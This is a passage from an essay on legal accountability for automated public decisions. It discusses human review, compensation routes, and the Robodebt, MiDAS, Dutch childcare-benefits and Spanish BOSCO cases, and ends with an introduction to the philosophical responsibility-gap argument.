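Few people now defend review that consists only of a signature. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the parliamentary committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that they must be allowed, and able in practice, to act on that view in the time available.

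Time is the easiest condition to check. A head of office who signs 84 drafts in a seven-hour day has five minutes for each. If it takes 20 minutes to read a file properly, they can review only 21 a day. The municipality must hire more reviewers, send them fewer drafts, or accept that most of the signatures mean very little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which time pressure made people rely more on software, so hurried reviewers are likely to do the job less well.

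Green cites evidence that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends practising on cases in which the system is known to be wrong. Adensamer and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which participants had to spot faulty recommendations from a system that had previously worked well, and all of them were complacent to some degree. Green also cites evidence that explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more when it is wrong.

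The order of work may matter more than explanations. In some experiments, people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its recommendation. The caseworker could read Parent A's file and write down whether the illness seems serious before looking at the score. Hiding which draft came from the machine, as in the administrative Turing test, serves a similar purpose. Both methods use some of the time the software was supposed to save.

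Formal permission to refuse a recommendation is not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the system should not damage an official's career, as it might if managers judge staff by how many cases they close. If an official may not depart from the recommendation at all, the public authority has probably fettered its discretion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that automation bias decreases when people expect to account for their decisions to others, which is some support for naming a responsible person, as Article 14 does.

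Finally, the authority must measure whether the review works. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends recording how often officials reject or correct the system's output, why they do so and how long they take. It warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and that someone should also examine individual cases. The municipality could also put 50 drafts with known mistakes among the real ones, then remove them before any letters go out. If the reviewers catch only ten, the municipality will know that its main safeguard misses most mistakes, and it could hardly go on blaming an official for missing the next one.

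Green doubts that such improvements can be enough. He argues that authorities buy algorithms because they predict better than the staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which is harder than making them. If an algorithm is so unreliable that officials must constantly overrule it, the authority should repair it or stop using it. He proposes that authorities justify each system in writing, with evidence that any human review works, and submit this justification for public review and approval before using the system.

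Green's argument is strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. It is weaker for Parent A, because whether an illness is "serious" is partly a legal judgement. Software that accurately reproduces old refusals isn't better than a caseworker at making that judgement. Green's proposal is also compatible with better review. An authority that had to prove its reviewers catch mistakes would have good reason to give them more than five minutes.

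But even excellent review would probably not have saved Parent A's claim. The 50 test drafts can contain only mistakes that someone at the municipality already knows about, and nobody there had noticed the new diagnosis. A head of office with plenty of time, good training and complete freedom to refuse might read the hospital's letter, compare it with the official list and sign in good conscience. They would still have to answer for the signature, with or without Article 14, but any blame belongs with whoever had the job of keeping the list and the training data up to date, or with the director who never gave anyone that job.

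## Who pays when a machine-assisted decision causes harm?

Blaming the right person does not compensate Parent A. Suppose the refusal stands for 14 months. Parent A stays at home with the child, falls behind on the mortgage and sells the family's flat for less than it is worth. Then the National Board of Appeal decides that the illness was serious after all.

### What a successful appeal leaves unpaid

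When an appeal body or court sets aside a refusal, the municipality usually has to pay the benefit it wrongly withheld. In most legal systems, Parent A needs a separate claim for the loss of the flat, because that loss followed from the refusal but is not part of the benefit. An English court that quashes an unlawful decision awards damages only if the claimant also proves a recognised wrong, such as negligence or a breach of human rights.

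One reason to separate unlawfulness from liability to pay is that an unlawful decision may not have caused any loss. A court may quash a refusal because the reasons were inadequate, and the authority may then lawfully refuse again with better ones. Another is that even careful officials will sometimes misread a difficult statute, and if the authority had to pay for every consequence, it would have less money for benefits. But if the authority doesn't pay, the family, which is usually least able to afford it, bears the loss.

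Mäntylä and colleagues explain that people in Finland must normally appeal first, if an appeal is possible, before they claim damages. Someone who never saw the refusal may therefore miss the chance to do either.

### What Parent A would have to prove

The table compares the main routes to compensation when a medical adviser used an old list of diagnoses and when software learned the old diagnosis from earlier decisions. No country offers all of these routes in this form.

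| Route | What the claimant must prove | The adviser's error | The software's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| State liability for fault | An official was careless, and this caused the loss | The adviser should have known the new diagnosis | Somebody was careless in buying, testing or maintaining the software |
| State liability without fault | The decision was unlawful and caused the loss | The refusal misapplied the statute | The same |
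| Misfeasance in public office | An official knowingly or recklessly abused a power | Somebody knew the list was wrong and used it anyway | Somebody knew the software was wrong and left it running |
| Constitutional claim | The authority violated a constitutional right, and the courts award damages for that | For example, Parent A had no fair chance to respond | The same |
| Claim against a supplier | The supplier owed Parent A a duty, or sold a defective product, and the law covers this kind of loss | Rarely relevant | The software was defective or the supplier careless |

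Using a machine makes the most difference where the claimant has to prove fault. Under the Finnish rules, the authority pays only if the work fell below what one could reasonably require, given its nature and purpose. That standard is fairly easy to state for a medical adviser, who should keep up with medicine. If no adviser saw the file, Parent A has to look for an earlier mistake, perhaps by someone who bought the software without testing it on rare illnesses. The wrong refusal does not prove that anyone was careless, because even well-tested software makes some errors.

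Where the claimant has to prove only that the decision was unlawful, a machine's involvement makes almost no difference to the claim. French courts, for example, treat an unlawful decision as a fault in itself. Parent A's claim would depend on what "serious" means and whether the refusal caused the loss, regardless of whether a person or a machine applied the old diagnosis.

Misfeasance, a wrong in English and Australian law, is the most demanding route to compensation. Justice Beach sets out its elements in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). A public officer must have acted beyond their powers, knowing this or being recklessly indifferent to it. They must also have intended or foreseen harm, or been recklessly indifferent to the risk of it, and the harm must have followed. The caseworker who had read about the new diagnosis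 and kept quiet might come close to meeting this test. Software has no knowledge or indifference of this kind, so a claimant always needs evidence about a person.

### Two faulty traffic lights

German judges dealt with a machine's faulty "decision" long before anyone automated benefits. On a Sunday morning in July 1963, a driver in Nuremberg entered a busy crossing on a green light and hit a car coming from the right. The other driver's traffic light was out, and a building site hid a second light on the far side of that street, which might have warned him. The first driver sued the city for 999 marks, and the case reached Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH).

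The driver lost on every ground in the BGH's *Versagen einer Verkehrssignalanlage* ("failure of a traffic signal", 1970). The judges found no fault, because the officials could reasonably think that one visible signal was enough for a street with two open lanes. The system had no safeguard against a failed red light, but it had met the latest technical standards when the city installed it. The judges also refused to make the city liable without fault, because Parliament had created such liability for railways, cars and aircraft but not for traffic lights, even though it must have known about the problem. Finally, they rejected his claim under a German rule that compensates people when the state unlawfully intrudes on their property. They reasoned that the city had at most created a dangerous situation, which had led to damage only because of further events.

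In December 1986, however, the same court held the authority liable for signals that had shown green in conflicting directions, which German lawyers call "hostile green". A statute in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia requires public-order authorities to pay for damage from their unlawful measures, whether or not anyone was at fault. A green light is an instruction to go, and it was unlawful to give that instruction to two conflicting streams of traffic at once, however well the officials had maintained the equipment.

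The two cases had different outcomes partly because of the statute and partly because of the signals. In 1963 the green light was correct and the other signal gave no instruction, whereas in the later case the equipment gave two instructions that could not both be right. A refused benefit resembles the later case because the refusal itself is the unlawful act.

When a human official makes an error, carelessness is often involved. A machine can break down even when everyone did their job, and a rule that requires fault then leaves the citizen with the loss. Parent A's software, however, reproduced the old decisions as its designers intended, which makes it easier to find a person who should have acted differently. The three largest public scandals about automated benefits were all of this kind.

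### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly received too much social security. The software took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half. (All sums here are in Australian dollars.) The software would assume an income of $500 in every fortnight, including those in which the person had correctly reported earning nothing. If the person could not explain the difference, the government demanded repayment.

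On these grounds, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and deducting money from later benefits.

People decided that an average could prove a debt, and the software did the averaging and made it possible to pursue so many people. Justice Beach quotes from the royal commission's report of July 2023. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned the need for new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The commission found that Morrison had "allowed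 Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the advice had changed. Morrison has rejected the commission's criticisms. Officials then kept the scheme going for years while a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt.

The victims' class action began in November 2019 with claims for negligence and for unjust enrichment, which means keeping money one has no right to. The government settled for about $112 million, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reports that when Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, he said that, given the choice between a conspiracy and a stuff-up, "one should usually choose a stuff-up". He was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful.

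The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. Two victims used them to challenge the settlement and to argue that five senior officials had committed misfeasance, for which the government was liable as their employer. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, and Justice Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. It consists of:

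- $475 million in compensation
- up to $60 million to run the payment scheme
- up to $13.5 million in legal costs.

Most people whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving anything. Others can receive $1,000 if they show some loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Close relatives of people whose deaths Robodebt contributed to can also claim if they became ill as a result. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people have registered and the scheme's total cost to the government is more than $2.4 billion. After the litigation funder takes its $35 million, the average payment would be about $3,500.

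The evidence about what officials knew had changed between the two settlements, though the averaging had not. No court tried the misfeasance claim, and Justice Beach accepted that the tort is hard to prove against individual officials, though he thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017. But if the officials had committed misfeasance, he wrote, it would have been "smooth sailing" to make the government liable.

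The officials pay nothing under the settlement. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct, but penalties such as fines and demotions could apply only to those still in the service. At the time of the 2025 settlement, the National Anti-Corruption Commission was investigating six people the royal commission had referred to it, according to the Mansfield Courier.

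### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a system called MiDAS decide by itself that people had obtained benefits by fraud. The system sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire and recorded fraud if they did not reply or ticked certain answers. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took wages and tax refunds to collect it. Many people never saw the questionnaire because the agency had put it in an online account they stopped using after their benefits ended.

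In 2016 the state checked about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and found 93 per cent of them wrong. WKAR (2017) reported that by August 2017 a larger review had covered more than 62,000 cases, and the agency had reversed about 44,000 and begun refunding $20.8 million. The computer had decided 40,195 of the reviewed cases alone, and about 85 per cent of those findings were wrong. Staff had taken part in the other 22,000 or so, of which roughly 10,000 were wrong. Involving staff seems to have roughly halved the error rate, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. It was still a very poor safeguard, because nearly half the cases involving staff ended in a wrong accusation of fraud.

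Here too, people chose the rules that the software applied. In its request for bids, the agency required a system that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". The consulting firm CSG had helped draft the request. CSG recommended spreading income evenly when an employer did not reply and the claimant gave no credible figures, the method that later failed in Australia. It also advised the agency to make the questionnaire clearer, but the agency ignored this advice. Stephen Geskey, a senior official and lawyer, testified that he had warned against the automatic fraud rules without success.

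Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910. He appealed online, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency accepted that he had done nothing wrong and declared its findings "null and void". It then returned the money. The lawsuit continued because returning the money did not compensate him for being without it or for losing it before anyone had heard him.

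In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can claim damages from the state for a violation of Michigan's constitution. The exceptions are when the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, and when that branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The majority found that neither exception applied, and rejected the state's argument that people could use the ordinary appeal procedure and had no right to damages. It also held that the state is liable for its agents' acts even if they were not following an official policy, so a claimant need not prove that a senior official ordered the violation. Justice Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature can create a right to damages.

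Such claims are much harder to bring under the US Constitution. According to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022), the US Supreme Court "all but eliminated" them a few weeks before *Bauserman*, except where Congress authorises them.

Michigan settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) explains that about 40,000 people were falsely accused, but only about 3,000 share the money. That comes to about $6,700 each before lawyers' fees. The claim concerned people who had lost property without a chance to defend themselves, so a false accusation alone was not enough. A third named claimant, Karl Williams, had dropped out because he missed a six-month deadline.

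### Suing the officials and the suppliers

Another group of MiDAS victims sued 19 members of the agency's staff and three contractors under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting for a state. Officials can defend themselves with qualified immunity, which protects them unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established.

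In 2019 the federal appeals court ruled that this defence does not succeed merely because the technology is new and no earlier case has dealt with it. The court held that officials may not cut off benefits without warning and a hearing, whether a person or a computer does it. By 2023, however, the judges had refused to let the victims sue as a class, and only four people's claims remained. All four had received notices and could have appealed before they lost anything. The appeals court found no earlier case that clearly prohibited this procedure and granted immunity to the last two officials, Geskey and the former director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. Moffett-Massey had already lost her post in a reassignment.

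The contractors were in a weaker position in one respect, because private companies could not claim qualified immunity there. Two of them, CSG and FAST, which built MiDAS, argued that the agency had made all the decisions. FAST added that MiDAS was not a "person" that anyone could sue. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Judge Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected these arguments, quoting the appeals court's earlier reply that "MiDAS did not create itself". A supplier can share liability if its work contributed to the harm and the agency's later errors were foreseeable. CSG had recommended parts of the method, and there was evidence that FAST's employees had helped write the forms. FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson replied that Michigan law had required the agency to appoint people to examine claims,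 so FAST could not rely on the law as it then stood.

This ruling only allowed the claims to continue towards a trial, and they were still pending when the appeals court ruled in 2023. But this ruling does show that a supplier can also be liable for harm caused by a decision that is the authority's act.

Even if the citizen can sue only the authority, the authority may recover some of the money under its contract with the supplier. FAST had promised that its product would comply with state and federal law. A contract may also require the supplier to indemnify the authority, which means repaying what the authority has to pay others. Suppliers therefore try to limit their liability. Suppose Parent A's municipality owes 60,000 kroner each to 300 families, or 18 million in total, and its contract limits the supplier's liability to 4 million. Even if the supplier caused the whole problem, local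 taxpayers pay the other 14 million. The families normally lose nothing from this limit, since they did not agree to it and can still claim from the municipality. But the limit gives the supplier less reason to look for rare illnesses that its software gets wrong.

A low limit on the supplier's liability can be reasonable, since the supplier may charge less in return and cannot control how the municipality uses the scores. The limit is hardest to defend when the supplier keeps its criteria secret, because the municipality then accepts a risk it cannot check.

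### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive an allowance for part of their childcare costs. For more than a decade, until 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused many thousands of them of fraud or demanded far more money than they owed.

The most damaging rule, which had nothing to do with software, let the authority reclaim a whole childcare allowance when parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year and the allowance was €10,000. If the parents could prove payment of only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, the authority often demanded the whole €10,000 back instead of correcting the difference. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency, and refused payment plans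 to parents they believed had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

From 2013, software helped choose which applications officials should check. It calculated a risk score based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then examined the high-scoring applications without being told why they had scored high. The software therefore discriminated in helping to determine who came under suspicion. The repayment rule that ruined many of the families under suspicion came from officials and judges. A fairer selection would have changed which families were suspected, but it would not have reduced the amounts they were told to repay.

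Most compensation came through a political decision and later legislation rather than individual lawsuits. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and more to those who could show greater losses. By 2025 it had recognised around 40,000 parents, at a cost of billions of euros. Parents did not have to identify a careless official or prove what the software had done to their file, but they often waited years for the government to recognise them, and assessing their full losses has been slow.

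The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful use of nationality. The fine passed from one public body to the state, so it cost taxpayers little, and officials paid none of it. The junior finance minister Menno Snel resigned in December 2019 and the whole government resigned in January 2021, although Mark Rutte stayed on as prime minister after the next election. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation because they considered the tax authority immune as part of the state and saw no evidence of crimes by individual officials.

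### What the new European rules on defective products cover

With a product liability claim, Parent A would not need to find a careless official. Under EU law, the maker of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it was not at fault. The 1985 rules did not clearly cover software. The new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that come onto the market or into use after 9 December 2026. A maker can also be liable for defects that arise later from updates or from what the system learns, as long as the maker still controls the system. The maker cannot exclude this liability in a contract. An authority that builds its own software may count as the maker.

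The directive will still not help most people when an authority wrongly refuses them a benefit, because it covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Its preamble excludes purely financial loss and discrimination as grounds for a claim. Parent A's missing income and the loss on the flat are both purely financial.

Parent A might have a claim for depression caused by the refusal, since personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. If the claim succeeded, the supplier would owe compensation for the illness and the resulting costs. But Parent A would first have to show that the software was defective, which under the directive means less safe than people are entitled to expect. Whether a program that misjudges benefit claims is "unsafe" in this sense is an open question.

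The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that would have suited Parent A better. It was not limited to physical harm, and it would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, though the claimant would still have had to prove the fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among governments and parliament.

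That leaves national law on the liability of public authorities and, in some cases, the GDPR. Anyone who suffers a loss, including a purely financial one, because an organisation broke the GDPR can claim compensation, and the organisation avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. If the municipality let software alone refuse the claim without a law that permitted this, Parent A would not need to show that an official was careless. But Parent A would have to show that the breach caused the loss, and the municipality could reply that a caseworker using the same outdated list would also have refused the claim.

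## Can citizens and courts find out what went wrong?

To win compensation, or even an appeal, Parent A may have to show what happened inside the municipality. In the manual version, the file contains the adviser's half page and the caseworker's notes on old precedents. A lawyer could read it in an hour and might notice how old the list of diagnoses was. In the fully automated version, the file may contain only the application and the refusal, because the mistake is in a model that learned from thousands of earlier decisions. The municipality has broken the same duty in both versions, but Parent A will find it harder to prove in the second.

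### How English judges usually get the facts

Sales explains that judges in judicial review rarely hear witnesses, because the dispute is usually about the law. They admit expert evidence only when they need it, for instance to understand a technical matter. They also don't normally order an authority to hand over its documents, a process that Lord Bingham said could be "costly, time-consuming, oppressive and unnecessary". Instead, they rely on the authority's duty of candour, which requires it to explain the relevant facts and its reasoning truthfully, even when this helps the other side.

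This works reasonably well if an official knows why they refused an application. But the municipality's staff could be candid and still not know that their software had learned an outdated diagnosis. Parent A might then need the program's code, the supplier's design documents, and an expert to interpret them. If the code is commercially valuable, the court might let only a few lawyers and experts see it. Sales expects courts may also have to let lawyers cross-examine each side's experts, which he calls "alien to the traditional judicial review process". All this would be slow, and the experts could easily cost more than the benefit is worth.

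A claimant must also apply promptly, normally within three months at most, and must first persuade a judge that the case is arguable. Sales wants judges to extend the deadline more readily when software made the decision, and he wants the duty of candour to apply before the claim begins. The second change would probably help Parent A more, since extra time is of little use to someone who cannot get the information.

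### Scores that the teachers could not check

The Houston teachers had a similar problem, because they could lose their jobs over secret scores that they could not check. In 2017 the federal court let them pursue their claim based on "due process", the constitutional requirement that the government follow a fair procedure before it takes away a job to which someone has a legal right.

The district did not check the scores either. Because the formula used results from across the district, correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores. A teacher who suspected a mistake therefore had to question the whole calculation without being able to see it.

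The teachers complained that they could not find out whether their scores were wrong, so they did not have to prove that any particular score was. The secrecy that would have defeated an ordinary appeal became the basis of their claim. The court also saw that the district could protect the company's trade secrets by no longer basing dismissals on secret scores. The case settled, so no court finally decided whether the procedure was unfair. But the ruling shows that an authority can get into legal trouble by relying on something it cannot let people check.

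A head teacher's bad appraisal can be as unfair as a bad score, but the teacher's lawyer can ask the head teacher which lessons they watched and what was wrong with them.

A supplier can also make a decision hard to check without deliberately hiding anything. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), point out that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. They write mainly about private companies, but a municipality that rents its software would be in the same position. Several firms may each hold part of the record. The customer's own logs often show the system's inputs and outputs, but not which version of the model was running, what instructions it received or what threshold was set for refusal.

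Suppose Parent A's appeal is heard 14 months after the refusal, and the supplier has replaced the model twice since. The municipality runs the application through the current model and gets an approval. This doesn't explain the original refusal, and if nobody kept the old version, perhaps nobody can explain it. The municipality still owes Parent A an explanation, so its contract should have required the supplier to keep old versions of the model.

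### Spain's electricity discount

Spain's *bono social* gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. People apply to an electricity company, which enters their details into a government program called BOSCO. The program shows a green or red flag with no explanation, and the company must follow it.

In September 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked the responsible ministry for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio revealed in 2019 that significant errors in BOSCO were preventing eligible people from getting the discount. It later told the courts that the program had refused widows and had demanded from large families a form of consent that the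 law did not require. Outsiders can therefore sometimes find errors without the code, but Civio wanted to know whether there were more.

Two lower courts refused to order the ministry to release the code. They reasoned that BOSCO was only a tool within an ordinary administrative procedure, so the resulting decision was still an official act that anyone who disagreed could challenge in the usual way. This is the claim of unchanged responsibility, and it is sound as a statement about attribution. But it gave little practical help to a widow who had received a red flag and no reasons. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount. Civio blamed the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals as well as the software, so the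 figure doesn't show how many people BOSCO wrongly refused.

Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, ruled for Civio in September 2025. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judges reasoned that the grounds for an automated decision lie in the criteria written into the code, so reading the code is a way to check whether the program follows the law. They also gave weight to the discount's purpose of protecting vulnerable people and to the lack of any independent body supervising such programs.

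The government had cited copyright and security as reasons to keep the code secret. The judges accepted that the state held the copyright, but gave it less weight than usual because the state had written the program for a public task, not to compete in a market. They added that a confidentiality agreement could reduce the risk of misuse. On security, government experts had warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and reach sensitive data, such as whether an applicant was disabled or had suffered gender-based violence. The Tribunal Supremo replied that releasing any program's code carries some risk of this kind, so the same argument would justify keeping all public software secret. Outside experts might also find weaknesses that the ministry had missed.

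This remedy suits BOSCO unusually well because BOSCO translates fixed legal rules into code, and a programmer can check the code against the rules. If Parent A obtained the code of software that had learned from old decisions, the code would mostly show how the software learned. The outdated diagnosis would be in the training data and the weights, so Parent A would need the old decisions, or permission to test the model. A private supplier would also have a stronger copyright argument than the Spanish state had.

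*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) goes further than the court and argues that public algorithms should be as transparent as regulations, because they too settle decisions in advance. The court had rejected the view that BOSCO was legally a regulation. The comparison is still fair for a program like BOSCO, because a rule wrongly translated into code affects everyone to whom it applies.

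The foundation won, but at the end of 2025, more than seven years after its request, it was still waiting for the code, according to Civio's *Management Report 2025*. That is too slow to be of much use to someone who needs help with this winter's electricity bill.

### One mistake or two thousand?

Civio (2025) reports that the Spanish judges took account of a "multiplier effect". An official filling in a form makes an occasional mistake, but an error in a program can deny thousands of people what they are owed. This effect can also help, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

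Suppose two offices each make 100,000 decisions a year and get 2 per cent of them wrong. In the manual office, the 2,000 errors are unrelated. One caseworker misread a date, for example, and another overlooked a letter. In the automated office, one misread rule causes all 2,000. In each office, 1 per cent of the people with a wrong decision appeal, and all 20 win.

The 20 appeals to the manual office correct 20 decisions. The errors there have no pattern for the appeals to reveal, and the other 1,980 remain. In the automated office, any of the appeals might lead someone to the misread rule. If each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 per cent.

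That calculation overstates the chance of revealing the rule because it treats the appeals as independent. If the letters give no reasons and the supplier keeps the rule secret, all 20 people face the same obstacle. Even if the appeals were independent, the chance that at least one would reveal the rule falls to about 18 per cent if each has only a 1 per cent chance.

| | Manual office | Automated office |
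|---|---|---|
| Chance that one appeal reveals a common cause | None | 10 per cent, or 1 per cent if the rule is hard to find |
| Chance that at least one of 20 appeals does | None | 88 per cent, or 18 per cent |
| Work needed to find every error | Reread 100,000 files, which takes about 33,000 hours at 20 minutes each | Correct the rule, rerun the cases and check the 2,000 results that change, which takes about 670 hours |
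| Harm if nobody appeals | 2,000 people this year, and probably different kinds of people next year | 2,000 people this year, and the same kind of people every year until someone corrects the rule |

Both offices would report the same error rate, but the automated office may concentrate the harm on one group. Suppose the misread rule concerns widows, and 2,500 widows apply to each office. The automated office wrongly refuses 2,000 of them, or 80 per cent. If the manual office makes mistakes equally often with everyone, it gets about 50 widows' cases wrong. A widow at the automated office may not suspect a mistake, because most of the other widows she knows have also been refused.

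Finding the common cause does not guarantee that anyone will correct it. A tribunal repeatedly rejected the averaging behind Robodebt, but officials kept using it. Appeals can also go to different judges, who each see one case and correct it as an isolated mistake. Sales notes that England has no formal procedure for examining claims about the same algorithm together, and suggests that courts use pilot cases or the methods of group litigation to do so.

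Courts may also hesitate to overturn old decisions. English judges have said that the risk of administrative chaos will not stop them from enforcing the law, but Sales finds it hard to identify cases in which they granted a remedy while expecting chaos. He would let courts give an authority time to put things right without forcing it to scrap an expensive system that generally works. That seems sensible, but an authority that can list the 2,000 affected people in a day has a weak excuse for leaving the decisions about them in place.

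A manual office can repeat one mistake too, as Parent A's municipality did with its old list of diagnoses. To trace the error, someone would have to go through the old refusals by hand and see which of them relied on the list. This kind of mistake may well be easier to correct when the process is automated, provided that somebody discovers it and the municipality has kept the data.

### What a good record can reveal

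Sales counts a good audit trail among the main advantages of automation. An audit trail records each step of a decision so that someone can review it later. A caseworker may leave a step out of the record, or write a note that makes a hasty decision look careful.

Records from software are especially useful for finding bias. Suppose a caseworker decides 200 borderline claims a year, half from mothers and half from fathers, and approves 60 per cent of the mothers' claims and 50 per cent of the fathers'. Each refusal has a respectable reason in the file. A statistician could not conclude much from the totals either, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15 per cent of the time.

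If software produced the same gap over 20,000 claims, chance could practically be ruled out. The mothers' claims might still have been stronger on average. But the municipality could rerun the fathers' refused claims with mothers as the applicants. If many were then approved, the father who was refused because of his low score would have better evidence of bias than he could ever get about a prejudiced official.

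Logs and reruns help only with the questions that someone thinks to ask. A complete log of Parent A's case would show that the software gave weight to the diagnosis, but not that doctors had changed their view of the illness. Parent A also cannot run these tests, although the municipality and its supplier can.

### Who has to prove it?

If Parent A cannot run the tests, their case depends heavily on what a court expects each side to prove. Sales asks whether someone who challenges an automated decision will have to prove that the entire system is flawed. He worries that this would give authorities more protection in cases that are already difficult for claimants.

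One obstacle is the UK Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in the *A* case on when a government policy is itself unlawful. Judges must ask whether officials can apply the policy lawfully, or whether its requirements will clearly lead to unlawful treatment in a "material and identifiable number of cases". The court did not want judges to work out statistically how much unfairness is too much. A program that misreads a rule about widows arguably meets this test for unlawfulness, because one can say in advance whose cases it will get wrong, but a model that makes unpredictable mistakes in 2 per cent of cases probably does not.

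Sales would shift the burden to the authority when there are signs of a wider problem, requiring it to explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the claimant's own case. He points out that courts already expect a party to supply information that only it has. In a 2023 case from the Bahamas, a campaign group argued that it could not afford to put up money for the other side's legal costs, but did not reveal whether its supporters could pay. The judges held that the group had failed to prove its point.

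Writing about Polish law in *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making*, Szot (2025) argues that secrecy in effect makes citizens prove a mistake without the information they need. He would put the burden on the authority from the start by requiring an "Algorithm Card" in the case file, which would state the software's purpose, its data, the outline of its logic, its version number and its error rate. Judges would ask whether the authority had used a suitable tool with correct data and had lawfully connected the output with its decision, but they would not inspect the code. They would treat a missing card as a serious procedural flaw. Many authorities would have to improve their records, since Polish state auditors found in 2023 that the government bodies they examined lacked full technical documentation of their algorithms.

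The weakness of Sales's approach is that Parent A needs some sign of a wider problem before the burden shifts, and one refusal is weak evidence. A few successful appeals about the same illness would be stronger evidence, as would a sharp rise in refusals after the municipality introduced the software. Szot avoids this difficulty, but a card giving the system's overall error rate would not show that the software is wrong about one rare illness.

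A judge could combine the two by accepting the card as a start and then asking for a specific test. If Parent A produces a doctor's letter explaining the new diagnosis, the judge could require the municipality to rerun its recent refusals for that illness and report how the software treated the newer medical evidence. This would take little work if the municipality had kept the right records. If it had not, or if its supplier refused to cooperate, the judge could hold the missing evidence against the municipality, which chose the supplier and agreed to the contract.

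## Can a machine leave nobody to blame?

Suppose the municipality hands over every record. The refusal turns out to have been wrong, but everyone who built, bought, tested and used the software did their job properly. There may then be nobody for Parent A to blame, although the municipality can still reverse the refusal and, under some legal rules, pay for the loss.

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when blame for a harm seems warranted but nobody meets the conditions for it. Whether a machine can create such a gap is a moral question, so a court cannot settle it by finding someone liable.

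### An argument from elevators and Mars

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument to which most of the later debate responds:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control what a learning machine does.
3. So for some of the harms that learning machines cause, nobody is to blame.

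The argument also assumes that the machine itself is not a fitting target of blame, which most people in the debate accept.

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. The maker explains in a manual what the machine will do, and so passes control to the operator. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This arrangement fails for a learning machine because its behaviour depends on what it has learned since it left the factory. In one of his examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Neither the maker nor the building's owner could have foreseen this.

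Programmers lose control gradually. They can reread and correct the rules they have written, but they can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it. If the network keeps learning while in use, even the test results go out of date.

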